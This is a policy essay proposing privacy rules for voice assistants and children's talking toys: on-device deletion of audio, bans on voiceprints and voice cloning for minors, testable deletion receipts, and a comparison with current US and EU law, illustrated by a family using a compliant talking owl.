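An outsider can check whether a voiceprint is stored on a device by disconnecting the device from the internet and seeing whether it still tells two people apart. If it does, the voiceprint is on the device, though the company might also have a copy. Measuring the device's traffic while someone sets up voice recognition gives some evidence of whether a copy was sent, but a voiceprint is only a few hundred numbers and easy to hide among other data, so an auditor has to check the company's servers.

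### Training, and the poor recognition of children

Keeping Max's recordings out of a model's training data would probably not stop the model from copying his voice. Kim and colleagues' cloning model copied ten chosen speakers with a similarity of 0.708. When they trained a new model without those ten people, the similarity was still 0.687, because the model could copy them from a clip, as it can with any stranger.

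They then developed a way to remove a speaker by retraining the model to produce speech in random other voices when given clips of that person. Similarity for the ten speakers fell to 0.169, about the same as between two different people, while similarity for everyone else fell only from 0.649 to 0.631. Listeners' ratings of the likeness fell from 4.44 to 1.28. The method also worked for a speaker who was not in the original training data.

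A cloning service could use this to honour requests from people who don't want their voices copied, but it would do little for a toy company's customers. The researchers used about 15 minutes of each person's speech to make the model forget them, so the company would need the recordings it should be deleting. The change also affects only one model, and a scammer can use another. The experiment removed at most ten speakers, and it is unclear what would happen with thousands.

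The case for keeping customers' audio out of training is therefore that training requires an archive of recordings. Someone has to store them, often for years, and staff have to listen to some of them to correct the transcripts. Deleting a recording does not change a model already trained on it. A large collection of children's speech could also make models better at copying children's voices in general.

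The strongest objection to the rule is that speech recognition works poorly for children, and improving it requires recordings of them. The need is real. Goodarzi and colleagues found that picture-story recordings improved recognition far more than cloned children's voices did, and that adding the clones to the recordings brought no further gain.

But the real recordings came from only 116 children and lasted 9.5 hours. A company with 68,000 toys could get that much speech from fewer than one customer in 500. It could recruit families for a separate study, explain the risks, pay them and delete the recordings on a fixed date. The children should use the toy itself in the study, because training on picture stories cut errors on speech from science lessons only from 22.2% to 21.7%. The company would have to pay for recruitment and transcription, and repeat the study for each language.

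An outsider can't tell from a finished model whose voices it was trained on. But a company can publish where its training recordings came from and let an auditor compare that list with its storage records. A company whose systems delete customers' audio after each reply would have little reason to refuse, since it would have no customer recordings to train on.

### Deleting every copy, with proof

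Backups and suppliers' copies can undo a policy of immediate deletion. Companies often say they can't remove one customer's data from a backup without rebuilding it. They can avoid this problem by encrypting each customer's data with a separate key and keeping the keys out of the backups. When a customer leaves, the company destroys the key, and every copy of the data becomes unreadable at once. The method takes careful engineering, because losing a key by accident also destroys data the customer wanted to keep.

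The company's contracts with suppliers should forbid them to store audio or pass it on, and should let the company's auditor check that they comply. The Apitor case shows why the company should also test what a supplier's software actually sends.

A company could document deletion with a receipt that lists each system and supplier that held the customer's data and when each deleted it. A receipt is only the company's own statement, so an independent auditor has to test it. The auditor can create accounts, speak known sentences to the devices, delete the accounts, and then search the servers, the suppliers' systems and a restored backup for those sentences. The auditor should publish the results, including how many of the sentences were found.

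### What changes for users under 18

Although an adult can agree to store recordings of all her requests, a child can't judge the risk of doing so. A parent who agrees for the child accepts a risk that may last into the child's adult life, so the permission for minors should be narrower. For example, a parent could turn on recording for a few days to solve a particular problem, with the audio going only to the parent's phone.

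**Voiceprints.** A toy that recognises Max by voice can greet him by name, which is pleasant but not necessary. He can tell the toy who he is or press a button with his picture on it. That is a small inconvenience compared with the risk that a voiceprint made at seven might still reveal something about him later, although nobody seems to have measured how long a child's voiceprint stays useful. A tester can check the rule by having two children use the toy in turn, without saying their names, and seeing whether it tells them apart.

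Some products let people clone their own voices. Goodarzi's team needed only about four seconds of a child's speech to clone it, so a feature like this would need very little of Max's speech. Companies should require an adult to read a random sentence aloud and should refuse voices that sound like a child's. This check will sometimes reject adults with high voices, who would need another way to show their age. Testers don't need real children, because commercial services can generate childlike voices. Tushar's team collected 16 for its experiments.

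Children who are about to lose the ability to speak need an exception. With the family's agreement, a hospital can record them to create a personal synthetic voice, so listening devices do not need a cloning feature.

Parents have a fair claim to know what a toy tells their child, and a text log without audio is usually enough. If a toy tells a child where to find knives, the dangerous part is the toy's reply, which the log records exactly because the software generated it as text before speaking it. The log of the child's speech will contain mistakes, perhaps one word in six. But it shows the words the software responded to, and an investigator needs those to understand the reply.

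Text is risky too, since most of what the toy company Bondu exposed was text. Keeping the log for thirty days would give parents time to read it, and the company can encrypt it so that only the parent's phone can open it. If something goes wrong, the parent can send the company that one exchange, and the company can keep it until it has settled the complaint. A court or the police may also order a company to preserve particular records. Neither case requires the company to keep every child's recordings in advance.

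Transcripts don't settle every dispute, because they can't show whether the toy shouted, whether a child was crying, or whether the recogniser got a crucial word wrong. If such a problem keeps happening, the parent can turn on the short recording period. A single incident that nobody recorded will sometimes stay unresolved, which is a drawback of the rule.

Teenagers also need some privacy from their parents. From about 13, it would be reasonable to show teenagers the text and their parents only the settings. The ban on voiceprints, training and cloning should stay the same, because a 16-year-old's voice is at least as useful to a scammer as a seven-year-old's.

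Protecting users until 18 requires a way to determine their age. A toy maker can treat every user as a child. A kitchen speaker can't reliably determine who is a minor, and asking everyone for identity documents would create a new collection of sensitive data. The better solution is to make the defaults for adults almost as strict as those for minors, so that mistaking a teenager for an adult makes little difference. The company then has to establish someone's age only when that person asks to store recordings, create a voiceprint or clone a voice.

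### Where the rules go beyond current law

Most of these rules ask for more than US law does, and several ask for more than European law.

| Rule | Closest current requirement | What the rule adds |
|---|---|---|
| Delete audio after the reply | US children's rule, if a company has no parental consent; EU guidance for all ages | Covers US adults, and children whose parents have consented |
| Nothing from false activations or bystanders | EU guidance on false activations | Covers US adults and all bystanders |
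| Permission that ends by itself | US children's rule requires consent and a published deletion date | Covers adults, and the consent itself runs out |
| Voiceprints treated like recordings | US children's rule, EU law and Illinois law cover voiceprints | One deadline for both |
| No training by default | US children's rule requires parental consent | Covers US adults; bans training on minors' recordings even with consent |
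| Deletion from backups and suppliers | FTC advice says deletion must reach backups | Proof that an outsider can test |
| No voiceprints of minors | Consent in the US and Illinois | A ban even with consent |
| No cloning of minors' voices | No specific ban in these laws | A ban, with a medical exception |
| Text for a limited time | US children's rule lets parents review data and bans indefinite storage | A limit of 30 days |
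| Protection until 18 | US children's rule ends at 13 | Five more years |

No law in the table requires on-device recognition, and a law probably shouldn't, because a rule that names a technology can become outdated. It is better to limit what data leaves the home and what the company keeps, and let engineers choose how to comply.

### A talking toy for a seven-year-old

Suppose Dana buys Max a talking owl built to these rules. She sets it up with her email address. The owl asks what to call him and stores "Max" in its own memory. The company doesn't receive his name or date of birth, and the app doesn't ask for Dana's contacts.

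Max presses the owl's wing and asks how owls sleep. The chip inside turns his question into text while he is talking and overwrites the sound. The owl sends the text to the company's server under a random identifier that changes every day. A supplier's language model writes an answer, under a contract that forbids the supplier to keep the question. The owl reads the answer aloud, and Dana's phone receives an encrypted copy of the question and answer. The server deletes its readable copy.

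One afternoon a friend visits, and both boys shout questions at once. The owl gets several words wrong and asks them to take turns. Because it has kept no audio of either boy, the company doesn't need to work out whose voice is whose or ask the friend's parents for permission. Later the owl mistakes a line from a cartoon for its wake-up phrase. It finds no request in the text, discards the text, and adds "activated by mistake, 5:40 pm" to the list in Dana's app.

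In the second month, Dana reads in the log that the owl told Max he could keep a secret from his parents. Without the log, she might never have noticed. She sends the exchange to the company, where staff can see what the owl said and which question it was answering. A recording of Max's voice would not have helped them. They change the software and, once they have closed the complaint, delete the exchange.

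The company wants the owl to understand young children better, so it invites some families to join a study. Dana declines, and the owl works as before. Another family accepts and gets a second owl with a red light that shows when it is recording. The company deletes that family's recordings on the date set in the agreement.

A thief who copied the company's files during these months would get Dana's email address and perhaps some encrypted text, but no recordings of Max or Dana. Dana's voice is probably the more useful one for a scam today. An intruder who stayed in the system could read questions as they arrived, and one who took control of the owl might turn on its microphone. Storage rules cannot prevent that, but a physical switch that cuts power to the microphone would at least protect the family when nobody is playing.

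Max loses interest in the owl. After it has not connected for 60 days, the company emails Dana that it will close the account in 30 days unless she objects. By then, the last text in her log has expired. She decides to delete the account at once and give the owl to a neighbour. A reset erases Max's name from the owl's memory. The company destroys the key to Dana's data, which makes the copies in its backups unreadable, and gets confirmation of deletion from the language-model supplier. It then emails Dana a receipt listing each system and the time of each deletion, and deletes her email address.
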